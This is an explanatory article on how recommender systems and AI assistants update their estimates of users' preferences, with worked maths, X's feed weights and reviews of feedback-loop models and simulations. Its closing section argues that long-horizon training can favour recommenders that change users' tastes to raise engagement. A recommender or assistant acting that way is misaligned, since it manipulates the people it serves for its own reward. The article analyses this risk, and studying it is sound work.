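# Self-adjusting recommendation algorithms and preference drift

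## How recommenders and assistants adjust their own weights

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. An assistant is an AI system that answers questions, gives advice or acts for a user, and may remember them between conversations. Both rely on an estimate of what the user wants. Some of that estimate can come from stated preferences, which users give in settings, surveys or instructions. In a large feed, most of it comes from revealed preferences, which the system infers from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. The system keeps updating the estimate from its own records, so its output can drift from what the user asked for. The user's tastes may also change, and the two changes can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

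A weight is a number that determines how much a feature counts when the system scores an item. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017), a law article about software that shops on people's behalf, contrasts two designs. In the simpler one, designers choose the decision parameters and their weights in advance to improve users' decisions. In the more advanced one, the software uses machine learning to redefine its own parameters by analyzing past data, "freeing the algorithm from pre-defined preferences". The article gives the example of a program that infers from a shopper's past actions that she likes to buy what her close friends buy, and changes its parameters to match, although neither she nor a designer specified that preference.

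Recommenders and assistants adjust their own weights within rules their designers set. The designers decide which actions count as evidence, how far one action moves a weight, and what quantity the system should maximise, but they give up control over where the weights end up for any particular person.

### From a click to new weights

When a user opens a feed, the software first gathers candidates, perhaps a few thousand items out of millions, using quick tests such as whether the user follows the author. A model scores each candidate. A ranker then puts the candidates in order, drops duplicates and blocked authors, and fills the screen from the top. The platform logs what it showed and what the user did. Later, a training program runs over the log and changes the weights so that the model would have predicted the recorded behaviour better, and the next feed uses the new weights. Because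 recommendations also shape the behaviour that the model is trained on, this process is a feedback loop.

In the simplest scoring model, an item vector x describes the item with one number per feature, and a user vector u holds the user's weight on each of those features. The score is their dot product, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up:

s = u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

A logistic function turns the score into a predicted probability of a click, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores approach 100%. Once the user has responded, the system records y = 1 for a click or y = 0 for none, and updates the weights:

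u ← u + η(y − p)x

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The rule comes from a standard measure of prediction error, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The slope of this error with respect to u is (p − y)x, and the update moves u one step in the opposite direction to reduce the error.

The term y − p is the surprise. With η = 1, a click the model rated 95% likely moves a weight by 0.05, and a click it rated 5% likely moves the weight by 0.95. The factor x confines the change to features of the item on the screen. If the feed never shows items with a given feature, the user's weight on that feature never changes, whether or not the user would have liked it.

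Suppose a user joins a feed with two topics, news and cooking, and declares equal interest in both. A news item has the vector (1, 0), a cooking item has (0, 1), and the user starts at u = (0, 0). Both scores are 0. The user clicks one news item. With η = 1, the weight on news becomes 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the weight on cooking stays at 0. The ranker divides the feed with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into shares:

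share of news = e^(βs_news) / (e^(βs_news) + e^(βs_cooking))

The steepness β controls how strongly the ranker favours the higher score. With β = 2, one click raises the share of news in the feed from half to 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%.

The user's declaration of equal interest remains unchanged in the settings, but the plain update rule uses it only to set the starting weights. A designer could change this by adding a term that pulls the weights slightly toward the declared values at every step.

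The size of the jump also depends on settings that the user never sees, such as the learning rate η. With η = 0.1, the same click would have raised news only to 52.5%. A high learning rate helps the system adapt quickly when people's interests really change, but it also makes the system overreact to stray clicks. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) proposes a way for engineers to profile models on this trade-off before choosing one.

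Later behaviour can correct the error. Say the user in fact clicks half of everything, news or cooking. The model now predicts 62% for news, so each further news item moves the weight by −0.12 on average, back toward zero. But the correction works only through what the feed shows, and evidence about cooking now arrives at roughly half its old rate. (If the user's tastes also respond to the feed, the loop can under some assumptions provably drive them to extremes.)

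Some feeds prevent the system from correcting its estimate. Suppose the user's true weights are (1, −1), a liking for news and a dislike of cooking, while the system's estimate is (0, 0). If every item mixes the two topics equally, so that x = (1, 1), the true score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the estimated score is also 0. The user clicks half the time, as the model predicts, so the average update is zero and the estimate stays wrong about both topics. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) gives a more general version of this result for preferences inferred from consumption. Offering one good at a time produces the most learning. Bundles that are orthogonal to the estimation error, as (1, 1) is to (1, −1), produce no expected surprise, so a provider can keep selling them without the mistaken estimate being corrected.

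### Three kinds of drift

Estimate drift is a change over time in a system's estimate of a user's preferences, whether or not the user has changed. In the news-and-cooking example, the estimate changed although the user did not. It would have been the same 73% if a houseguest had borrowed the phone and tapped a headline.

Natural preference change is a change in tastes that would have happened without the system's choices. For example, someone may read a lot of news in the two months before an election, whatever their feed shows them. Induced preference change is a change in tastes caused by what the system showed or said. For example, a user shown mostly news all spring might lose an interest in recipes that they would have kept with a balanced feed.

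Click logs alone cannot tell these apart. Suppose that in January a feed shows 100 news items and 100 cooking items, and the user clicks 50 of each. In June the log holds 73 clicks on news and 27 on cooking. Each of these histories produces exactly that record:

| What happened by June | Items shown (news / cooking) | Share clicked (news / cooking) | Clicks (news / cooking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate drift: the feed tilted, the user did not change | 146 / 54 | 50% / 50% | 73 / 27 |
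| Natural change: an election raised the user's interest in news | 100 / 100 | 73% / 27% | 73 / 27 |
| Induced change: a news-heavy spring altered the user's tastes, then the feed returned to balance | 100 / 100 | 73% / 27% | 73 / 27 |

Researchers could identify estimate drift from a record of June's exposure, meaning what the feed showed the user, because in that case the user still clicks half of whatever appears. They could not use that record to tell the effect of the election from the effect of the news-heavy spring feed. A full history would show that the spring feed was heavy on news, but a user with an election coming might have changed just as much without it. To tell natural from induced change, researchers need to know how the user would have changed with a different feed, and no log contains that. They have to give comparable people different feeds or assume something about how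 people change.

Exposure records also have gaps. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news, found that clicks were more concentrated than logged exposures. Entropy, a measure of how evenly things are spread, was 0.540 for clicks and 0.835 for exposures. A mismatch remained after the auditors equalised the number of items on each side. The logged exposures only partly accounted for the clicks and did not include everything users saw.

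A recommender that ignores its own influence on its data will estimate its users' preferences incorrectly. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) shows that the usual estimate is biased because it treats ratings as independent, when in fact each recommendation affects the ratings used to choose the next one. In its illustration, two users both like drama films but differ in other ways. The system recommends drama to both and both rate it highly, so it keeps recommending the same things to both and eventually infers, wrongly, that their preferences are the same.

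*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a large behavioural study that users adapt their behaviour to shape what they will see later. Someone might skip a cooking video they would have enjoyed to avoid a feed full of cooking. Clicks therefore depend on users' beliefs about the algorithm as well as their interests, so the y in the update rule is uncertain evidence of interest.

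Assumptions can fill part of the gap. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, set out conditions under which a single snapshot of everyone's ratings is enough to recover the ratings users would have given without the recommender's influence, but one cannot tell from the snapshot alone whether those conditions hold. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also score items by a dot product, but their u is the user's actual taste, which changes over time and which nobody observes in real interactions. To infer it, they assume a known rule for how tastes produce choices. They define natural change as the path a user's tastes would follow under a recommender that shows items at random. This makes natural change computable, but a random feed also influences users, and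 they offer it only as an approximation to having no recommender.

Engineering papers often use "preference drift" more narrowly. *MEMOIR* (2026), a recommendation method tested on Amazon reviews, measures drift by how far the mix of product categories shifts from one time window to the next, how much a user's average rating varies, and what fraction of the items is new. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a user's history into stages by looking for jumps in meaning, long pauses and changes in category. Both papers compare category mixes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no categories in common. For the clicks in the table, the divergence between January and June is about 0.04 in every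 row. All of these measures are computed from the interaction record. They can improve predictions, but they cannot establish that a person's tastes changed or why.

### What current systems add

The social network X publishes code for its "For You" feed, so readers can check how much of the toy model a large system uses. According to X's May description (X, 2026), one part of the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network. For that search, one neural network turns the user's features and history into a vector, a second turns each post into a vector, and the system retrieves the posts whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's. This is the toy model's formula, s = u·x, except that the features are learned in training and have no names like "news" or "cooking".

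A larger model then scores the candidates. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and X adapted it from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The model uses the user's record of likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict the probability of each kind of action the user might take on a post. The post's final score is the sum of weight × P(action) over all the actions.

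X published its working values for those weights in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of times people have already taken it on the post. The penalty for a report is so large partly because the average predicted probability is more than a thousand times lower for a report than for a like.

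Suppose two hypothetical posts each have a 0.01% chance of being reported. The first has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. The second has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.147. The second post scores almost twice as high, even though the user is less likely to like it.

One feed therefore uses both of Gal and Elkin-Koren's designs. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that the model learns the probabilities and a separate layer combines them using configured weights. These weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading, Mick follows the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, around the start of December, −55.72. The first two changes are increases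 of exactly 10%, which looks more like manual adjustment than the output of a learning procedure. Relative to the weight on a like, the penalty shrank from about 86 times as large to 79 times, because the like weight had risen to 0.708 by December. Mick nevertheless presents the series as a growing penalty.

A learned sequence model also responds to a click at two speeds. The click joins the model's input history, so the next feed can differ without any change to the weights. (On X, the blogger notes, a refresh within three minutes may reuse posts already scored.) Later, when the model is trained on the logs, the click helps change weights that apply to every user. The user vector was the toy version's only memory, while X's system combines a stored representation of each user with their recent history.

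Several companies are now merging the stages of the cycle. In generative recommendation, each item becomes a short string of tokens, like a word spelled from a special alphabet, and the model produces the next item token by token as a language model produces text. Li and colleagues write the probability of the next item as a product:

P(next item | history) = ∏ₘ P(token m | earlier tokens, history)

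*TGR* (2026) describes replacing a production pipeline one piece at a time while keeping the existing safety filters and business rules around each new model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages at Yandex Music. In a live test, the model raised the number of active users by 1.41%. Sun and Liu (2026), in *OneRanker*, combined generation and ranking for advertising on Tencent's WeiXin Channels, partly because modeling users' interests did not by itself serve what they call business value. The value of sales rose by 1.34% in the first phase of the rollout.

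These mergers change where a designer's preferences are found. A person can read them in X's table of weights. In Gryphon-v2, the ranking part learns only from the scores of a larger "teacher" model, so the trade-off between one kind of response and another comes from whatever the teacher learned to favour.

Systems also differ in how many future steps they are trained to optimise for. A myopic system, like the news-and-cooking feed, trains only on the immediate response to each recommendation, maximising the expected value of r_t, the engagement at step t. A long-horizon system trains to maximise expected total engagement or reward over many future steps, r_t + r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) and so on. It usually does this by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out ways of acting and strengthens those that earn more reward. Carroll and colleagues described long-horizon training as a growing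 trend in 2022, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Later engagement depends on how the user has changed by then, so changing the user can be one way to raise the total. A myopic objective lacks that incentive, though a myopic system can still change people as a side effect.

An assistant can adapt to a user without any change in its weights. Suppose someone asks twice for vegetarian recipes because a guest is coming to dinner. The assistant's software may save the line "user is vegetarian" and give it to the language model at the start of the next conversation. The model is the same for every user, and only the saved text differs. Instead of applying the update η(y − p)x, the software selects what to save, what to keep and when to retrieve it. The mistaken note is also estimate drift, because the user's diet never changed. But if the product displays its saved notes, the user can read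 and delete this one, which isn't possible with an entry in a learned vector.

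## Mathematical models and simulations of the feedback loop

A myopic recommender gains nothing by changing users' tastes, but the feedback loop may still change both those tastes and the system's estimates of them. Researchers have explored both possibilities by choosing a rule for how users react to recommendations, then using proofs or simulations to work out the long-run effects. Much of what they find depends on this rule, which they assume rather than measure.

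### Growing interest and narrowing selection

People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguish them in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. An echo chamber is a change in the user, whose interest in an item (or dislike of it) grows stronger with repeated exposure. A filter bubble is a narrow selection of items by the system. The system can narrow its selection without the user's tastes changing, and those tastes can become extreme even when the system picks items at random.

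Their model gives each item a number μ_t, the user's interest in it at step t, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. To study the user alone, they first suppose that the system shows one item forever. In the simplest version, interest follows a straight-line rule:

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k)μ_t + b

With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, ten showings raise interest to 2.59 if k = 0.1 and lower it to 0.35 if k = −0.1, even though the system does the same thing in both cases. With more showings, interest keeps growing exponentially in the first case and fades toward zero in the second, as it might for someone who is tiring of a song.

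In the general version, chance can affect each change in interest. Jiang and colleagues call interest weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, its distance from the starting value exceeds any given bound at some point, even if it keeps falling back. They call it strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given bound.

Weak degeneracy requires only a continuity condition and some level of interest at or above which showing an item has some chance of raising interest, and at or below which it has some chance of lowering it. Interest that follows a random walk, with no reinforcement, meets these conditions. So does interest that always tends back to its starting point but is subject to normally distributed noise, although it could take an extremely long time to pass a high bound. A proof of weak degeneracy is therefore little evidence of an echo chamber.

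Strong degeneracy also requires that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size and that, once interest is far enough from the middle, each showing moves it outward by at least some fixed amount on average. Under these assumptions, interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, as long as the system keeps showing the item.

The recommender system affects how fast preferences drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a feed that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each item had its own step size δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click raised the user's interest in the item by δ, and the lack of a click lowered it by δ. For about half the items δ is negative, so a click lowers interest. Interest in those items tends back toward zero and does not meet the condition for strong degeneracy, contrary to the paper's claim that interest in every item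 must run to an extreme.

The simulations compared five recommenders. One chose items at random. The "Oracle" had access to the user's true interests and showed the top five items. Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method learned from clicks while still trying uncertain items. Thompson sampling draws each item's click rate at random from the range that the evidence allows, while the upper confidence bound method adds a bonus to items it has rarely shown. The "Optimal Oracle" had access to the δ values and showed the items with the largest values, which maximises clicks over the long run. Interests moved fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, the upper confidence bound method and random choice. All except random choice soon narrowed the feed to five items.

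In this model, accurate prediction speeds up preference drift, even if the system's objective does not reward drift. Users click most on the items they like best, and those clicks further increase their interest.

Exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain, has a mixed effect. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the Oracle's scores, interests moved faster, because the noise sometimes brought in items with a larger δ that the fixed top five had left out. As they added more noise, the movement slowed.

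The favoured remedy for runaway interests is to keep adding items while continuously exploring at random. A system can cap how often it shows each item only if new items arrive at least in proportion to the number of showings, because otherwise the average number of showings per item eventually exceeds any cap. In the simulations, random choice and the upper confidence bound method stopped the runaway growth when the pool of items grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling stopped it only when the pool grew in proportion to time, and under the two oracles interests ran away at every growth rate tested. But the model treats items as independent, so watching one baking video has no effect on interest in the next. If interest carries over between similar items, adding near-copies would do little to stop the runaway growth.

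### The sensitive user

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, drop the assumption of independent items. Their system is the news-and-cooking feed in general form, with the same scores s = u·x, logistic predictions σ(s) and softmax, which now gives the probability f(x) of showing each item x. Write π(x) for the user's actual chance of liking the item. The average update is then

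u ← u + η Σ f(x) (π(x) − σ(s_x)) x

What is new is the user. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the gap between the actual and the predicted chance follows a fixed rule:

π(x) − σ(s) = γ · α · r(s), with r(z) = K·z·e^(−z²)

The constant K ≈ 2.33 keeps the drift function, r, between −1 and 1. The factor α keeps π between 0 and 1; it equals 1 − σ(s) when the score s is positive or zero and σ(s) when s is negative. The user's sensitivity, γ, is between 0 and 1. Drift is zero at a score of 0, peaks at a score of about 0.71 and then fades, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions are unlikely to move much further.

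Under this rule, the true chance of a like is higher than the system predicts when the prediction is above 50%, and lower when it is below 50%. The user's taste is determined entirely by the prediction and this shift.

Suppose the rule is applied to one item with one feature, x = 1, so that the score equals u. The starting values are u = 0.50, γ = 0.5 and η = 1. The system predicts a like with probability σ(0.50) = 0.622, so α = 1 − 0.622 = 0.378. The drift function gives r(0.50) = 2.33 × 0.50 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.908. The gap is 0.5 × 0.378 × 0.908 ≈ 0.17, so the score rises to about 0.67. A second step raises it to about 0.84.

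When γ = 0, the gap is zero and the score stays at 0.50. The table adds two users whom Kalimeris and colleagues do not consider. One tires of the item, so the drift has the opposite sign. The other likes it exactly half the time, whatever the system does.

| User | Predicted chance of a like | Actual chance | Score after one step | Score after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (γ = 0.5) | 62% | 79% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
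| No drift (γ = 0) | 62% | 62% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tires of the item (drift reversed) | 62% | 45% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Fixed taste of 50% | 62% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.28 |

All four rows use the same software. The score grows only for the user the modeller assumes will reinforce the prediction, so the result comes from the assumption about drift.

### Why the norm always grows

The general theorem concerns the norm of u, which is the length of the vector, ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + …). A longer vector means larger scores, and so predictions nearer to 0% or 100%. Substituting the drift rule into the update gives

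u_(t+1) = u_t + M u_t, where M = Σ c_x x xᵀ

Each c_x = η · f(x) · γ · α · K · e^(−s²) is positive. Now take the dot product of u with Mu:

u·Mu = Σ c_x (u·x)²

No term in this sum is negative, and the sum is zero only if every item has a score of zero. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the item features have full rank, meaning that the items together vary in every direction of the feature space. Under this assumption, only u = 0 gives every item a score of zero. A fixed point is a vector at which the average update is zero, so u = 0 is the only fixed point. At u = 0, the system predicts that the user has a 50% chance of liking each item.

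From any other starting point, the squared length after a step is

‖u_(t+1)‖² = ‖u_t‖² + 2 u·Mu + ‖Mu‖²

Both added terms are positive, so the norm grows at every step. A user who starts close to zero moves away from it, and the only fixed point is unstable.

Without the full-rank condition, the model can have other fixed points. If every item mixes news and cooking equally, as in the earlier example with x = (1, 1), then u = (1, −1) gives every item a score of zero and is also a fixed point.

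The theorem is about the system's estimate, and it applies to the user's tastes only because the model ties them to that estimate. It also doesn't establish the rate of growth, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question. In the one-item case, the steps soon become tiny because the drift fades at high scores. The score takes roughly 8,000 steps to reach 3, a predicted chance of 95%, and more than 12 million to reach 4, which is 98%. Since the theorem holds for any positive learning rates, a designer could shrink η quickly enough for the norm to grow at every step and still level off.

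Kalimeris and colleagues also state a stronger result, that every nonzero score keeps its sign and grows in size if the features are decorrelated. This means that XXᵀ is the identity matrix, where the columns of X are the items. Their proof treats XᵀX as the identity too, which is correct only when there are exactly as many items as features. With more items, the result can fail. Suppose there are two features and three items, A, B and C, that point in directions 120° apart and have lengths that make XXᵀ the identity. The user's scores are 0.008 for A, 0.70 for B and −0.71 for C. The feed shows B about four times as often as C, and learning from B pulls u away from A. After one step with β = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1, this pull has changed A's score to −0.015, turning a slight liking into a slight dislike. The theorem about the norm does not depend on this result.

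In their simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues used 15 features and either 100,000 artificial items or items from two public datasets, MovieLens (films) and Yahoo (songs). The norm grew in every setting. The average predicted chance of a like moved toward 100% for items with positive scores and toward 0% for the rest. The feed also narrowed, with most of its probability going to the few items that had best matched the initial estimate. It narrowed faster with a larger β, which favours high scores more strongly, and with a more sensitive user. When the simulations used responses to 30 sampled items per step instead of the average update, the norm still grew, but the narrowing was less clear and varied widely between runs.

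These simulations took their item features and starting vectors from MovieLens and Yahoo data on films and songs, but they used the drift rule to generate every later response. They therefore could not test whether people reinforce their preferences in this way.

Kalimeris and colleagues also tried two remedies. They cut the share of a "problematic" kind of item from 1% of the catalogue to 0.1%. For a user who already leaned toward such items, the feed's probability of showing them kept rising anyway, because similar but acceptable items acted as a bridge. Slower updates to u reduced both the growth and the narrowing. (They also ran a live test at Facebook, where they reduced some users' exposure to borderline videos, but it did not measure whether anyone's tastes had been growing.)

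### Tastes that turn instead of growing

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, also assume that people move toward what they like and away from what they dislike. The difference is that they fix the strength of a taste and let only its direction change. A vector p of length 1 stands for the user's actual taste, and a vector q of length 1 stands for an item. After the user consumes the item, the taste becomes

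p ← p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

In this formula η measures how strongly one item affects the user, not how fast the software learns. The dot product p·q is the user's rating of the item, and it equals the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors. Each showing multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. If the system keeps showing the same item, the angle therefore obeys

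tan θ_t = tan θ_0 / (1 + η)^t

Suppose a user's taste starts 60° from an item, for a rating of 0.5, and η = 0.1. After 10 showings, the angle is about 34° and the rating is 0.83. After 20, the angle is about 14° and the rating is 0.97. If the taste starts more than 90° away, the user dislikes the item, and the taste turns toward the item's exact opposite.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender in their model can succeed by repeatedly showing a user any single item with a positive initial rating. Its regret, the total shortfall from perfect ratings, then stays below a constant however long the system runs. A rising rating is therefore not evidence that the system has found the user's taste, since the user's taste may have shifted toward the item.

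The feedback loop need not polarise the population. If each user keeps receiving the available item nearest to their own taste, people end up spread over many items, but everyone who began near a given item ends up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variation mode collapse.

In this model, a system can keep a user's taste close to where it started by showing a random mix of items. Always showing the nearest item slowly draws the user's taste toward that item. Suppose two items lie 30° to either side of the user's taste, and the system shows each half the time. The mix then pulls along the original taste with strength cos² 30° = 0.75 and across it with strength sin² 30° = 0.25, so the taste stays close to where it was. If the items lie 60° to either side, the strengths swap, and the taste moves away. In general, the taste settles in the direction of the strongest pull,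 the dominant eigenvector of the matrix Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ, where α_i is the probability of showing item i and q_i is that item's vector.

The guarantee holds only if the catalogue contains suitable items, users become less sensitive to recommendations over time, and the system has an estimate of the initial taste. Every item shown to obtain that estimate changes the taste a little. The model also does not include natural preference change. For a real person, a policy that held tastes at their starting point would also resist changes that would have happened anyway.

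In the models by Kalimeris and colleagues and by Dean and Morgenstern, recommendations reinforce users' tastes. In the first model, tastes grow stronger without limit, while in the second they keep their strength and align with whatever the system shows. Neither model covers boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern note would make the feedback negative.

### Simulations in which tastes stay fixed

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome. Researchers can also find out which assumption is responsible by switching them off one at a time. Simulations in which users' tastes never change are useful for this, because any drift must come from the system or from how users respond to its recommendations. Researchers cannot learn from a simulation whether real users fit the assumptions, or how large the effect would be on a live platform.

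Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) ran an influential early simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences. At each step, every user picked one item based on its position in the recommended list and what they knew of its value. The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list, including random order and an ideal recommender with access to each item's true value to the user.

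The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how similar users' behaviour became. The index is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. When they trained the recommenders only once, similarity rose slightly above the level under the ideal recommender and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step, similarity stayed above that level for every method except random order, even though users' preferences stayed fixed. This added similarity brought no matching gain in value to users, and those who got less value tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to someone else's.

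The size of that effect depends on which users one compares. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person whom the recommender represented as most similar, and those pairs changed with each retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) paired users by their true, stable preferences instead. In a largely unchanged simulation, the original pairing made every recommender look more homogenising than the ideal one, and the new pairing did not. Both definitions are reasonable. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for such studies, reran the experiment with 400 trials per recommender where the original had ten, but more trials only average out random noise. They cannot settle which pairs are the right ones to compare. (Chaney and colleagues also matched users at random, and found extra similarity under every method except random order.)

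In other simulations, the results depend almost entirely on the rule for how users behave. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated MovieLens users who watched every film the system recommended and rated it exactly as the system had predicted. The average distance between the films recommended to a user, based on descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 to 6.30 within ten rounds. Noordeh and colleagues stress that the fall is seven times the statistical uncertainty, but that uncertainty covers only the variation within the simulation. The simulated users could never correct the system's predictions because they always confirmed them, which no real audience does.

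Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated the other extreme, in which users chose at random from a list of 30 recommendations and gave nearly everything a high rating. Over 50 rounds of retraining on four datasets, the recommendations as a whole still concentrated on fewer items under nearly every algorithm. The exception was a neural network called NeuMF, which increased diversity on the smallest dataset. Since the users expressed no preference among the items on their lists, this narrowing is a filter bubble in Jiang and colleagues' sense, without an echo chamber causing it.

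Holzleitner and colleagues also tested methods that reorder each list to include less popular items. On a dense film dataset, these methods reduced the bias toward popular items throughout the 50 rounds, but only when given a large weight. On a sparse dataset of product ratings, the benefit was often small.

### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's consumption more concentrated. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. For example, if everyone adds the same three bestsellers to their usual reading, each person reads more widely, but those bestsellers make up a larger share of all the books read.

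Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, examined the paradox by simulating eight recommenders, using purchase data from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening data from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. After an initial period of real data, each simulation covered two years, with the recommender retrained every month. The simulated users bought or listened as often as the real ones had.

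The main setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from the system's list of 20 instead of choosing independently. Barlacchi and colleagues tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When choosing independently, users drew from candidates that were 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own past and 20% items new to them.

The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, where a higher value means less diversity. The coefficient is 0 when a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when one item out of many dominates.

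At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had clearly lower individual Gini coefficients, meaning their listening was more diverse. On Amazon, the individual differences were small and depended on the recommender. The population-wide Gini coefficient on Amazon generally rose with adoption, as in the paradox earlier studies described. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, it rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption.

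When Barlacchi and colleagues instead followed each adoption rate through time, individual diversity fell steadily under every recommender and on both datasets. Both findings can hold at once. In a hypothetical example, the individual Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over two years with no adoption, and from 0.30 to 0.50 with full adoption. Consumption is then more diverse with full adoption on any given date, but it still narrows over time for everyone.

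Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually reduces diversity. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it sounds, because they report the decline at all adoption rates, including zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. They also find that the adoption rate mainly affects the starting level and has little effect on the trend. Much of the decline could therefore come from the rule for independent choices, under which 80% of a user's candidates are already popular or already familiar. Isolating the effect of recommendations in this simulation requires comparing different adoption rates on the same date, and that comparison shows a gain on Last.fm.

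The gain should also be interpreted with caution, because the Gini coefficient measures how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they already consume. A person who plays only two artists equally often has a coefficient of 0, the most even possible. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the individual coefficients, but the number of listeners per artist barely changed. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as people dividing their attention differently among familiar artists rather than exploring new ones.

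The effects on similarity between users also differed by setting. On Amazon, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases as adoption went from zero to full. On Last.fm, where users had far more items to choose from, the largest increase was about 15%. These effects are not changes in taste, because the model doesn't include a separate liking for particular kinds of item, such as coffee or jazz, that could grow or fade. Apart from random noise, a simulated user's own preferences depend on how popular items are and how varied that user's past consumption was.

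### Recommenders that use language models

Many newer recommenders use a large language model to write user profiles, generate extra training data or pick the items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) ran three such systems through five rounds of recommendation and retraining on data about films, books and local businesses. In the main experiments, simulated users consumed everything the system recommended, which the paper describes as a stress test, not a realistic condition.

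Some of the errors were there from the start. For the film data, 93% of the language model's guesses about users' occupations did not match the recorded ones. It labelled many users "film critic", an occupation not in the dataset. Retraining did not correct these errors, and the rate for occupations was still above 93% in the last round. The recommendations also favoured popular items more strongly over successive rounds.

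Park and colleagues then looked at how the systems represented users. In A-LLMRec, where a language model chooses the recommendations directly, they sorted the film users into two groups by their final positions in the system's vector space and traced the groups back through the earlier rounds. The distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 to 9.29, although the two groups had almost the same mix of film genres in their histories and the system recommended items of similar popularity to both. This looks like pure estimate drift, because the system represented users as increasingly different when their recorded tastes were nearly alike.

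Sorting users by where they ended up produces some of that growth by itself, because the groups are bound to look most separate in the final round. But Park and colleagues found much weaker separation or none when they applied the same procedure to LightGCN, a conventional recommender, so the sorting probably does not explain all of the growth.

Park and colleagues also looked for a cause. A-LLMRec reads a user's history as text before making recommendations, and after a few rounds that history contains the system's own earlier picks. The researchers checked which item in each history received the most attention, a number inside the model that indicates how heavily it draws on each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, that item was one of the system's past recommendations. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output, but the result is consistent with a loop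 in which the system learns mostly from its own recommendations.

When Park and colleagues replaced half of the simulated consumption with items that users had really chosen, that share dropped to between 45% and 65%. The biases and invented details remained but were generally weaker. On the film data, A-LLMRec's recall (the share of the items users really consumed that it recommended) fell by up to 6% over the five rounds when it learned only from its own picks, but rose by 24% when half of the data came from real choices.

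## Simulations of systems that gain by changing their users

In most of the models so far, recommendations change users only as a side effect. A long-horizon system may also score higher because it changes them. The argument that training will favour such changes has three premises:

1. Some users, or some states of the same user, are easier to predict or satisfy than others.
2. Recommendations can move users toward those states.
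3. Training rewards the system for the engagement that follows.

If all three hold, training favours recommendations that move users, even if no designer intended it.

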